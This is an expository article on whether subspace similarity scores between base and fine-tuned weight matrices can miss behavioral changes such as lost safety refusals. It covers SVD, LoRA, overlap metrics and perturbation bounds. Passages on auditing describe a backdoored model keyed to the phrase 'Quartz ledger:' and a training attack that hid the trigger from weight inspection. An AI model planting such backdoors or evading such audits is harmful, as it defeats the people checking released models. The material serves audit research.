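# Do Subspace Similarity Metrics Miss Behaviorally Important Fine-Tuning Changes?

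## Weight matrices, fine-tuning and the question at issue

Subspace similarity metrics compare two matrices by the directions along which each acts most strongly. In research on language models, the two matrices usually come from the same place in a network before and after fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. A score near 1 means that the dominant directions have hardly moved. Researchers often find scores that high, but they may not mean that the model itself has hardly changed. This matters most for safety, for instance when judging whether a model still refuses to help with a crime.

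### What a weight matrix does

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, the network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, that passes through all the layers. Each part of a layer takes its input from this vector through a linear map and adds its result back through another.

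Each of those linear maps is a weight matrix, a grid of learned numbers W that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The attention part has four of them (the query, key, value and output matrices). The feed-forward part of the original design has two, with a nonlinear step in between that replaces negative numbers with zero. The smallest model that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Its token vectors have 4,096 entries, and its feed-forward part works internally with vectors of 14,336 entries, so a single feed-forward matrix holds about 59 million numbers. A researcher learns very little from comparing two such matrices entry by entry, so the usual first step is to break each one into simpler pieces.

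### Input direction, strength, output direction

The standard way to do this is the singular value decomposition, or SVD. It writes any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, which is the same as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The right singular vectors vᵢ are input directions, the left singular vectors uᵢ are output directions, and the singular values σᵢ are nonnegative strengths, listed from largest to smallest. All the vectors have length 1. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. To multiply x by W, we take the component of x along each vᵢ, multiply it by σᵢ, and add the result to the output along uᵢ.

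The 2-by-2 matrix with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3) has (0.6, 0.8) as its first input direction, which it sends to (10, 0). The first output direction is therefore (1, 0), and the first strength is 10. The second input direction, (−0.8, 0.6), goes to (0, 5), so the second output direction is (0, 1) and the second strength is 5. Any other input is a mixture of the two input directions. For example, (1, 0) is 0.6 times the first plus −0.8 times the second, so the output is 0.6 × 10 along (1, 0) plus −0.8 × 5 along (0, 1). This gives (6, −4), the matrix's first column.

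According to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, the singular vectors determine which directions a layer is sensitive to, and the singular values determine how strongly it responds along them. *Beyond Components* (2025) treats each term of the sum as a candidate for a separate subfunction. Work on image models offers some support for this. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decomposed attention heads in CLIP, a model that links pictures to text, and found that one head's leading output direction matched phrases such as "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". (They write vectors as rows, so their left singular vectors are the inputs and their right ones the outputs.) But every matrix has such a decomposition, including a random one, and there is no mathematical guarantee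 that a singular vector corresponds to anything a person would recognize.

The k input directions with the largest singular values span the top-k input subspace, and the matching output directions span the top-k output subspace. Subspace overlap measures how nearly two such subspaces coincide, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How fine-tuning changes the matrices

Call the model before the training under study the base model and the one after it the fine-tuned model. For each weight matrix the update is the difference between the two:

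ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out in *Watch the Weights* that, given the same input a, a weight update ΔW changes a single layer's output by exactly ΔW·a. In a whole network, the layer's input changes too because earlier layers have their own updates, so effects can build up or cancel across layers.

Full fine-tuning can change every number in the model, so ΔW can be any matrix of the right shape. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) in *LoRA*, trains far fewer numbers. It freezes the base matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, up to a constant scaling factor. The layer then computes Wx + BAx. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the chosen rank r is 8, then B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so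 the update is zero when training begins. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues trained only the query and value matrices at rank 4, which cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. LoRA caps the rank of the update, which limits how many directions the update can have but not how large it can be along them. After training, the product BA can be added to W. The result has the same shape as W, so any comparison that works on a fully fine-tuned matrix also works on this one.

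Full fine-tuning and LoRA differ in which numbers training can change. The training signal is a separate choice. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model is trained on prompts with example answers and learns to predict each answer token by token. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and receives a reward only when a program can confirm that an answer is correct, as with a math result or a formatting instruction. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name RLVR. Developers commonly use both methods, with a stage of preference tuning in between, which trains the model on comparisons of better and worse answers.

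These stages visibly change a model's behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base model Llama 3.1 405B and to Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of it. The base model named George W. Bush, then drifted into text about executive orders, plant-breeding treaties and the 2009 calendar. The Tülu model answered in two sentences. Both gave the correct answer, but they differed in the distribution of text each would produce from the same prompt. A behavioral shift is a change in this distribution on a stated set of inputs.

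### Safety training

Safety training usually teaches a model to decline harmful requests, using the same kinds of algorithms as other fine-tuning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's version as SFT on model-written example answers that a second model screens for safety, followed by reinforcement learning. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from rewarding correct refusals to rewarding the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, so a severely unsafe answer receives no reward however helpful it is.

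Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how much such training achieves. They gave harmful requests from two benchmarks to successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which has an Instruct line that answers directly and a Think line that reasons at length first. An automated judge marked each final answer safe or unsafe.

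| OLMo 3 7B version | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Most of the drop in the rate of unsafe answers occurs by the end of SFT. The base model's figure probably understates the shift, because a rambling answer that gives no harmful help counts as safe even though the model hasn't refused. Fine-tuning can also raise the rate. A version trained directly from the base with reinforcement learning on a general mix of tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests.

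Behavior also depends on the model's settings and the wording of the prompt, not only on the weights. The Qwen3 models have a switch for step-by-step reasoning, and when Latif and colleagues turned it on in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the unsafe rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% with no change to the weights. Yuan and colleagues show that OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material but refused a blunter request for the same information. A claim that a model's safety behavior did or did not change therefore means little unless it specifies the prompts and settings.

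### Why researchers compare weights before and after

One reason to study how fine-tuning changes weight matrices is to make fine-tuning more efficient. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA on the hypothesis that useful updates have low rank, which can be checked in the weights of trained models. Yu and colleagues found that the leading singular vectors stay largely in place during fine-tuning. They then built a method that freezes all the singular vectors and trains only a small block of coefficients, which set the strengths of the leading vectors and how they mix. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, it performed about as well as other parameter-efficient methods while training 0.2% of the parameters.

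Another is to explain forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared models with nearly the same accuracy on the new task and found that they had forgotten different amounts. Models trained with LoRA usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned models, though with some training settings they forgot more. Accuracy on the new task could not explain the difference, so Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for a cause in the singular vectors.

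The third reason is auditing. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single model, Llama-2 7B, on the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025, and developers often release such weights without the full training data. One of them might contain a backdoor, which is bad behavior triggered by a hidden phrase. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the example of a small model that corrects a user's wrong guess about a capital city unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the guess. Because the vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens and triggers are several tokens long, an auditor has almost no chance of finding the phrase by trying prompts at random, but can inspect all the weights.

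These uses require different things from a similarity score. Someone designing a training method can treat high overlap as a geometric fact and test directly whether the method works. An auditor who is reassured by high overlap is using it in place of a behavioral test on inputs nobody has thought to try, and an error could lead them to approve a dangerous model.

### Two questions

One valid example would be enough to prove that subspace overlap can be near 1 while behavior changes greatly. For a single matrix, we can construct one by replacing the second row of the earlier 2-by-2 matrix, (−4, 3), with (4, −3). The strongest input direction, its output direction and its strength stay the same, so the overlap between the top-1 subspaces is 1. But the output for the input (−0.8, 0.6) changes from (0, 5) to (0, −5), and if the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, that signal disappears.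 The update here is large, with entries of 8 and −6. Determining whether something similar can happen in a whole network, and with a small update, takes more argument.

An invented matrix is no evidence of whether real fine-tuning drastically alters behavior, and safety behavior in particular, while leaving subspace overlap high. Fine-tuning starts from the base weights and moves in small steps that improve a score on particular data, so the matrices it reaches are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of all possible matrices. Such cases may be possible but almost never occur, or they may be routine.

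Research on backdoors has found the same gap. Khilar reviews cryptographic results in which an adversary plants a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect, and notes that all of them assume the adversary constructs the weights directly. When the adversary has to install the backdoor by training on poisoned data, Khilar cites an argument that an inspector with access to the weights can reconstruct whatever training can put in. The possibility results still matter when someone has a motive to seek out the rare case. Khilar also built an attack that penalized the detection statistic during training, and the backdoor still worked but the method no longer recovered its trigger.

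For ordinary fine-tuning, the evidence has to include both the overlap between models' weights and the same models' behavior on stated prompts. The fall from 39.0% to 3.9% in OLMo 3 is evidence only about behavior. The overlap can also be measured for that model, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the weights from every stage of its training.

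## How subspace similarity is defined and what it leaves out

Researchers use several scores to compare a base matrix W with its fine-tuned version W̃, and the same pair of matrices can get 0.7 on one score and 1 on another. All the scores start from the singular value decompositions of the two matrices. A tilde marks anything from the fine-tuned model, so the i-th output direction is uᵢ for W and ũᵢ for W̃. The same formulas work for the input directions vᵢ.

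### Comparing singular vectors one by one

The simplest score is the matched-vector cosine:

|uᵢᵀũᵢ|

The vectors uᵢ and ũᵢ have length 1, so the product uᵢᵀũᵢ is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The formula takes the absolute value because flipping the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ unchanged, and software may return either version. The formula doesn't include the singular values, but their order determines which vectors are compared. Suppose the two largest are 10 and 9.9, and fine-tuning raises the second to 10.1. The two vectors trade places in the list, and both matched-vector cosines drop to 0 although neither direction has moved. When singular values are close, even a small update can also rotate their vectors into each other, as the next section explains.

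The best-match cosine avoids the problem of order. It compares a fine-tuned vector with every base vector and keeps the largest result:

maxⱼ |uⱼᵀũᵢ|

Shuttleworth and colleagues call a leading singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its best match on this score falls below a chosen threshold. In their main analysis, they checked the top ten output directions of each matrix and tried a range of thresholds.

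A direction can have a low best match and still lie in the space that the base vectors span. A square matrix of full rank has as many singular vectors as dimensions, so every direction is some combination of them. Shuttleworth and colleagues show that in n dimensions the best match can be as low as 1/√n, when a vector is an equal mix of all n base vectors. For n = 4,096 that is 0.016. Even an equal mix of the two strongest base directions has a best match of only 0.71. A score has to compare whole subspaces to rate such a mixture as familiar.

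### Principal angles

Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, but using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. For example, two planes in three-dimensional space that meet along a line at 60° have principal angles of 0° and 60°. The first is 0° because both planes contain the line.

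In practice, the principal angles can be calculated without a search. Let Uₖ be the matrix whose columns are u₁ to uₖ, and let Ũₖ be the matching matrix for the fine-tuned vectors. The k-by-k matrix UₖᵀŨₖ contains the cosine between every leading base vector and every leading fine-tuned vector, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) gives the derivation. Any vector of length 1 in the base subspace has the form Uₖa, and any in the fine-tuned subspace has the form Ũₖb, where a and b also have length 1. The cosine between the two is aᵀ(UₖᵀŨₖ)b. Its maximum is the largest singular value of UₖᵀŨₖ, which is the cosine of the first angle. The remaining singular values give the other angles in turn. For the two planes, UₖᵀŨₖ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and its singular values, 1 and 0.5, are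 the cosines of 0° and 60°. *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973) developed accurate ways to compute these angles.

*Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) points out that principal angles depend only on the two subspaces, not on which perpendicular vectors describe each one. Replacing u₁ and u₂ with two other perpendicular vectors in the same plane only multiplies UₖᵀŨₖ by a rotation, which does not affect its singular values. *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)* (2022) shows that rotating both subspaces together also leaves the angles unchanged.

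The result is still a list of k numbers. According to *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019), no single angle can fully describe the relative position of two subspaces in high dimensions, but researchers who compare hundreds of matrices usually want one number per matrix.

### Subspace overlap

The usual choice is the average squared cosine:

overlap = ‖UₖᵀŨₖ‖_F² / k = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

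Here ‖ ‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The sum of squared entries always equals the sum of squared singular values, so the two forms agree. The planes at 60° have an overlap of (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

Each leading fine-tuned vector has a part inside the base model's top-k subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The overlap is the average squared length of the inside part, so fairly large movements out of the subspace lower it only slightly. At an overlap of 0.99, a typical leading vector still has a perpendicular part of length 0.1, and at 0.96 that length is 0.2.

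Hu and colleagues introduced this measure to the study of fine-tuning in the LoRA paper, where they used it to compare what training runs with different ranks or random starting points had learned. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) use it to compare models before and after fine-tuning, mostly models trained on satellite images. They average two overlaps, one for the output subspaces and one for the input subspaces, because fine-tuning can preserve one while rotating the other. They call this average the Spectral Stability Index.

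The table shows how three scores respond to changes in the two leading output directions of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Each cosine column gives the values for the first and second fine-tuned vectors.

| Change to the two leading output directions | Matched-vector cosines | Best-match cosines | Overlap, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They trade places | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Both turn by 45° within their plane | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 |
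| The second turns by 60° toward the third base direction | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.87 | 0.625 |
| An equal mix of all the weaker base directions replaces the second | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.016 | 0.5 |

Papers also scale the overlap differently. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (Magakyan, Reisizadeh et al., 2026) takes its square root, so an overlap of 0.64 becomes a similarity of 0.8. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) allows the two subspaces to differ in size. It takes just enough leading directions from each matrix to reach a chosen share of that matrix's squared Frobenius norm, then divides the overlap by the smaller of the two dimensions. A small subspace that lies entirely inside a much larger one therefore gets a perfect score.

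### Chance levels and the choice of k

Two unrelated subspaces still overlap to some degree. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) proves that the expected overlap of two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space is exactly k/d. The intuition is that the squared length of a random vector spreads evenly, on average, over d perpendicular directions, so a fixed subspace with k of those directions contains k/d of it. For d = 4,096, the chance levels are:

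| k | Expected overlap of random subspaces |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.008 |
| 512 | 0.125 |
| 2,048 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 1 |

In the last row, both subspaces are the whole space, so any two matrices, even random ones, would have an overlap of 1, and the score is uninformative. An overlap of 0.9 is far above chance at k = 32, but at k = 2,048 it is only four-fifths of the way from chance to a perfect score.

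Most feed-forward matrices are not square, so the overlap expected by chance differs between their two sides. In the smallest Llama 3 model, one side has 4,096 dimensions and the other has 14,336. At k = 4,096, the overlap on the smaller side is always 1, regardless of fine-tuning, and the overlap expected by chance on the larger side is 0.29. Averaging the two sides would therefore give about 0.64 for two unrelated matrices.

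Ponkshe and colleagues give the overlap expected by chance between two subspaces of different sizes as the larger subspace's dimension divided by d, the dimension of the full space. Random subspaces of 100 and 1,000 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space therefore overlap by 0.24 on average.

*GCPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, uses "overlap" differently, to mean the share of an update that lies in the leading subspaces on either the input or the output side. For a square matrix, the expected share for a random update is 1 − (1 − k/d)², which is 0.016 at k = 32 and 0.75 at k = 2,048. The paper reports how far a measured value exceeds this chance level. The same comparison would also help with ordinary subspace overlap when k is large.

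Every choice of k has drawbacks. A large k raises the similarity expected by chance and gives weak directions the same weight as strong ones, while a small k leaves most of the matrix out of the comparison. Turkoglu and colleagues chose 32 to concentrate on the strongest directions. They kept it the same for models of different widths, reasoning that the number of directions fine-tuning needs depends on the task, not the model's width.

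### What can change while the overlap stays high

The overlap formula contains no singular values, so they can change without affecting the overlap as long as the same k directions have the largest ones. Suppose a matrix has singular values 10, 8 and 1, and fine-tuning changes them to 40, 2 and 1 without moving any singular vector. The top-2 overlap and all the cosines are 1, but the relative update size, the Frobenius norm of the update divided by that of the base matrix, is 2.4. The overlap would fall only if the second value dropped below 1, because the third direction would then replace the second in the top 2.

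Singular-value fine-tuning works entirely through such changes, keeping the singular vectors of each matrix fixed and training only their strengths. Turkoglu and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning on tasks that involve labeling regions of satellite images. Across five models and three benchmarks, it averaged 42.3% on a measure of how well the predicted regions match the true ones, compared with 44.5% for full fine-tuning. The newly trained output layers probably account for part of this performance. On a fourth benchmark, which involves classifying crops from a series of images, four of the models scored 11 to 16 points lower with singular-value fine-tuning than with full fine-tuning. Changing the strengths alone can therefore achieve much of what full fine-tuning does on some tasks, but not on all of them.

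In ordinary fine-tuning of language models, the singular values may matter less. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an arithmetic card game, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. The singular values changed by no more than 0.005. Restoring the values from an earlier stage of training hardly changed accuracy, while restoring the earlier singular vectors had a much larger effect.

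More seriously, the overlap leaves out which input goes to which output, because it compares input directions and output directions separately. For example, the base matrix might act on a plane of inputs as 2·I, where I is the identity matrix, so that it sends (1, 0) to (2, 0). The fine-tuned matrix might act on the same plane as 2·R, where R is a rotation by 90°, so that it sends (1, 0) to (0, 2). The input plane, the output plane and both singular values are unchanged, so the overlap is 1 for both inputs and outputs, even though every input in the plane now produces an output perpendicular to the old one.

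The relative update size may not reveal this change either. If the plane belongs to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix whose other singular values are all 1, the update has a Frobenius norm of 4 and the base matrix has a norm of 64, so the relative update size is about 6%.

In an even simpler case, fine-tuning could flip the sign of the matrix's strongest term, from σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ to −σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. The matrix would then produce the opposite output for the input it amplifies most, v₁, but every score would still be perfect because the scores ignore the signs of the cosines. Multiplying the output and input cosines would detect the change, since their product, (u₁ᵀũ₁)(v₁ᵀṽ₁), would be −1 instead of 1.

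Both examples follow from a general rule. The leading part of the base matrix is UₖΣₖVₖᵀ, where Σₖ is a k-by-k diagonal block containing the k largest singular values. Replacing Σₖ with any other k-by-k block M, and leaving the rest of the matrix unchanged, keeps the overlap at exactly 1, provided that the smallest singular value of M stays above σₖ₊₁, the largest one outside the block. M has its own singular value decomposition, M = PSQᵀ, so the new leading output directions are the columns of UₖP and the new leading input directions are the columns of VₖQ. These are mixtures of the old directions and span the same two subspaces. The block has 1,024 entries that are free to change at k = 32, and 262,144 at k = 512. The coefficients that Yu and colleagues train form such a block.

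Magakyan and colleagues apply the same idea to LoRA updates. They train several tasks together and write the update for task i as BΛᵢA. All the tasks share B and A, and only the small r-by-r matrix Λᵢ is specific to each task. One of their motivating examples pairs counting the letters in a list with counting the numbers. If every Λᵢ is invertible, the updates for any two tasks have identical input and output subspaces, so their overlap is 1 even when their Λᵢ matrices differ.

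The overlap also leaves out every singular direction below rank k. At k = 32, that excludes 4,064 of the 4,096 directions in a matrix with that many. Fine-tuning could set all of their strengths to zero and the overlap would still be 1. These directions are not negligible in real models. Wang, Gu and Huang (2026) found in *VeFA* that roughly the top two-thirds of the singular directions account for 99% of the squared Frobenius norm in the weight matrices of CLIP, RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium. They describe this as a concentrated spectrum, but two-thirds of the directions is far more than the 32 that a typical comparison covers.

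Results for Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, show how much can change outside the top 32. Turkoglu and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions, one for forecasts at the original training resolution and one for a finer grid. In the feed-forward layers, the relative update size was 0.060 for the first and 0.235 for the second. The effective rank of the update, which estimates how many directions it uses, rose from 14% to 76% of the maximum, but the Spectral Stability Index fell only from 0.997 to 0.953.

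Finally, averaging can hide a large change in a single direction. If fine-tuning replaces one of the k leading directions with something perpendicular to the whole base subspace and preserves the rest, the overlap is (k − 1)/k:

| k | Overlap after one direction is entirely new |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.875 |
| 32 | 0.969 |
| 512 | 0.998 |

An overlap of 0.969 at k = 32 can also mean that all 32 principal angles are about 10°. These are very different changes, and the full list of angles would distinguish them. The largest principal angle, which *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* recommends as a measure of distance between subspaces, would also distinguish them, because it is 90° in one case and about 10° in the other. Averaging over matrices can also hide a large change in a single matrix. In a model with 200 weight matrices, the overlap for one could fall from 1 to 0.5, and the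 average would still be 0.9975 if the others stayed at 1.

### When the weights differ but the function does not

Subspace comparisons can also err in the opposite direction and show a large change when the model's behavior hasn't changed. The hidden units of a feed-forward layer, which are the entries of its internal vector, have no natural order. Reordering the rows of the first weight matrix and the columns of the second in the same way changes both matrices but leaves the output the same for every input.

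Wang and colleagues give an example with two hidden units. The first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second is the single row (5, 6). Swapping the units changes the first matrix's rows to (3, 4) and (1, 2) and the second matrix to (6, 5). For the input (1, 1), the hidden values change from (3, 7) to (7, 3), but the output is 57 both times. A nonlinear step between the matrices makes no difference, because it acts on each unit separately. However, the highest cosine between any output direction of the original first matrix and any output direction of the new one is only 0.74.

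Wang and colleagues conclude that cosines between singular vectors are a poor basis for defining intruder dimensions. They propose a definition that uses subspaces and describe it as unaffected by reordering the hidden units. That is true when the subspace fills the whole space, but not in general, because reordering moves the output subspace too. In their example, the top-1 overlap of the output directions is 0.74², or about 0.55. The input directions of the first matrix do not move, so their overlap is 1. In a large model, randomly shuffling thousands of hidden units would typically reduce the overlap on the affected side to near chance, while the model's answers would stay the same.

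LoRA allows even more freedom of this kind. For any invertible r-by-r matrix R, the factors BR and R⁻¹A have the same product as B and A. Two training runs can therefore end with very different factors but exactly the same update. Wang and colleagues note that the attention matrices have a similar freedom, since some of them act only through their products.

Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to shuffle hidden units, because its steps are small. Such false alarms are more likely when an auditor compares models from separate pretraining runs, or when someone has deliberately rearranged a model before uploading it. In those cases, the auditor has to match up the hidden units before comparing the matrices, and should compare products such as BA instead of their factors.

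## Spectral gaps and the stability of singular vectors

Matrix perturbation theory describes how the singular values and singular vectors of a matrix change when we add another matrix to it. In fine-tuning, the added matrix is the update ΔW. A small update changes the singular values only slightly, but it can turn individual singular vectors by a large angle. How far they can turn depends on the spectral gap, the difference between neighboring singular values.

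### Weyl's inequality

The theorems in this section measure the update by its spectral norm, ‖ΔW‖, which is its largest singular value. This is the length of the longest output that ΔW can produce from an input of length 1. Weyl's inequality, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Methods for Data Science*, give for matrices of any shape, limits how far each singular value can move:

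|σ̃ᵢ − σᵢ| ≤ ‖ΔW‖ for every i

No singular value can change by more than the spectral norm of the update, whatever the matrix, the update or the gaps between singular values. If that norm is 0.01, the fine-tuned matrix's i-th singular value, σ̃ᵢ, is within 0.01 of the original i-th singular value.

Any small update therefore leaves the singular values almost unchanged, as Jin and colleagues found in their Llama and Qwen models. However, a large update can also leave them unchanged. The 90° rotation in the previous section preserved every singular value, even though the update had a spectral norm of 2.8 and the matrix's largest singular value was 2.

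### A two-by-two example

Let the base matrix W have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1 − g). Its singular values are 1 and 1 − g, so the gap is g. The update has zeros on the diagonal and a small number ε off it, so the fine-tuned matrix has rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1 − g). Both matrices are symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so each matrix's input and output directions coincide, and one angle describes how both rotate.

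The leading direction is the one that the matrix stretches most. For a vector of length 1 at angle θ to the first axis, the fine-tuned matrix has the following strength along that vector:

1 − g·sin²θ + ε·sin 2θ

Turning away from the first axis costs g·sin²θ, because the second direction is weaker. It also gains ε·sin 2θ, because the update links the two directions. The strength is greatest where tan 2θ = 2ε/g, so the leading direction turns by

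θ = ½·arctan(2ε/g)

Even a slight turn loses more than it gains when the gap is large. If the gap is close to zero, turning loses almost nothing, and the direction moves nearly 45°. The table gives the results for ε = 0.01.

| Gap g | Rotation | Matched-vector cosine | Overlap, k = 1 | Overlap, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1° | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.995 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 22.5° | 0.924 | 0.854 | 1 |
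| 0.001 | 43.6° | 0.725 | 0.525 | 1 |

Every row uses the same update, which swaps the two entries of the input and multiplies them by 0.01. For any input of length 1, this changes the output by exactly 0.01. The output therefore changes by the same amount whether the singular vectors rotate by 43.6° or by 1.1°.

The plane spanned by the two directions does not move. This is trivial in a 2-by-2 matrix, where the plane is the whole space, but it also holds when the two directions belong to a much larger matrix whose other singular values are all below 0.4, as long as the update affects only those two directions.

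Chen and colleagues use a similar example in which the gap shrinks along with the update. The base matrix is diagonal, with entries 1 + ε and 1 − ε, and the new matrix has rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1). The leading direction turns by exactly 45° for any nonzero ε, however small, so the size of the update alone cannot bound the rotation.

### The Davis–Kahan theorem

The classical theorems compare the size of the update with the gap. Davis and Kahan published a short paper on the problem, *Some new bounds on perturbation of subspaces* (1969), and then gave the full theory in *The rotation of eigenvectors by a perturbation. III* (1970). Their results concern symmetric matrices and use eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix only rescales, and eigenvalues, the scaling factors. For a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, these are the same as the singular vectors and singular values.

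Li, in *Relative Perturbation Theory*, lists four theorems from the 1970 paper, named after sin θ, tan θ, sin 2θ and tan 2θ. The sin θ theorem is the one usually meant by "the Davis–Kahan theorem". For the k largest eigenvalues, it is

sin θ_max ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / δ, where δ = λₖ − λ̃ₖ₊₁

Here θ_max is the largest principal angle between the top-k subspaces of W and W̃, λₖ is the k-th largest eigenvalue of the base matrix, and λ̃ₖ₊₁ is the (k+1)-th largest eigenvalue of the fine-tuned matrix. The theorem requires δ to be positive.

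The reason for dividing by the gap is a short calculation. Take a leading eigenvector uᵢ of the base matrix and an eigenvector ũⱼ of the fine-tuned matrix from outside its top k. Since ΔW = W̃ − W, and each matrix only rescales its own eigenvectors,

ũⱼᵀ ΔW uᵢ = ũⱼᵀ W̃ uᵢ − ũⱼᵀ W uᵢ = (λ̃ⱼ − λᵢ) ũⱼᵀuᵢ

Dividing both sides by the difference in eigenvalues gives

ũⱼᵀuᵢ = ũⱼᵀ ΔW uᵢ / (λ̃ⱼ − λᵢ)

The left side is the cosine between an old leading direction and a new direction outside the top k. It is zero if the two are still perpendicular. The numerator on the right measures how strongly the update links these two directions, and the denominator is the spectral gap between them. Chen and colleagues prove the theorem by applying this identity to all such pairs at once, then bounding the size of the linking part of the update by ‖ΔW‖.

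In the 2-by-2 example with a gap of 0.5, the theorem limits the rotation to 1.1°, almost exactly the true value. With a gap of 0.001, the bound is 72° and the true rotation is 43.6°.

### Wedin's theorem for singular subspaces

Most weight matrices are not symmetric, and many are not square. Wedin, in *Perturbation Bounds in Connection with Singular Value Decomposition* (1972), extended the sin θ theorem to matrices of any shape. Chen and colleagues give a convenient form that uses only the singular values of the base matrix. If ‖ΔW‖ is smaller than the gap σₖ − σₖ₊₁, then

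sin θ_max ≤ max(‖ΔW Vₖ‖, ‖ΔWᵀ Uₖ‖) / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖ΔW‖)

The limit applies to both the input and output subspaces. The columns of Vₖ and Uₖ are the base matrix's k leading input and output directions. The first term in the numerator measures how strongly the update acts on the leading input directions, and the second measures how strongly it contributes to the leading output directions. Neither term can exceed ‖ΔW‖. The denominator subtracts ‖ΔW‖ because, by Weyl's inequality, fine-tuning can narrow the gap by shifting the singular values.

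The proof has to treat the two sides together, because a rotation of the input directions affects the output directions and vice versa. Let s be the sine of the largest angle on whichever side has turned more, and let m be the numerator above. Chen and colleagues show that

σₖ·s ≤ (σₖ₊₁ + ‖ΔW‖)·s + m

Moving the terms with s to one side gives the theorem, in which the gap multiplies s. Wedin also derives the spectral norm result from the symmetric case. He places W and its transpose in the off-diagonal blocks of a larger symmetric matrix, whose nonzero eigenvalues are σᵢ and −σᵢ, and applies the Davis–Kahan theorem to this matrix.

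The limit on the angle gives a lower bound on subspace overlap, since 1 minus the overlap is the average squared sine of the principal angles. If ‖ΔW‖ is a tenth of the gap, every sine is at most 0.1/0.9, so the overlap is at least 0.988. If it is a quarter of the gap, the overlap is at least 0.889. At half the gap, the lower bound is 0.

*A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) gives an example showing that the guarantee can fail once the update's spectral norm exceeds half the gap. In its smallest version with k = 2, the base matrix has 3, 3, 1 and 1 on its diagonal, and the new matrix has 1.99, 1.99, 2 and 2. The gap is 2 and the update's spectral norm is 1.01. The update changes the order of the singular vectors without rotating them. The directions with the largest values are now the third and fourth instead of the first and second,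 so the overlap drops from 1 to 0.

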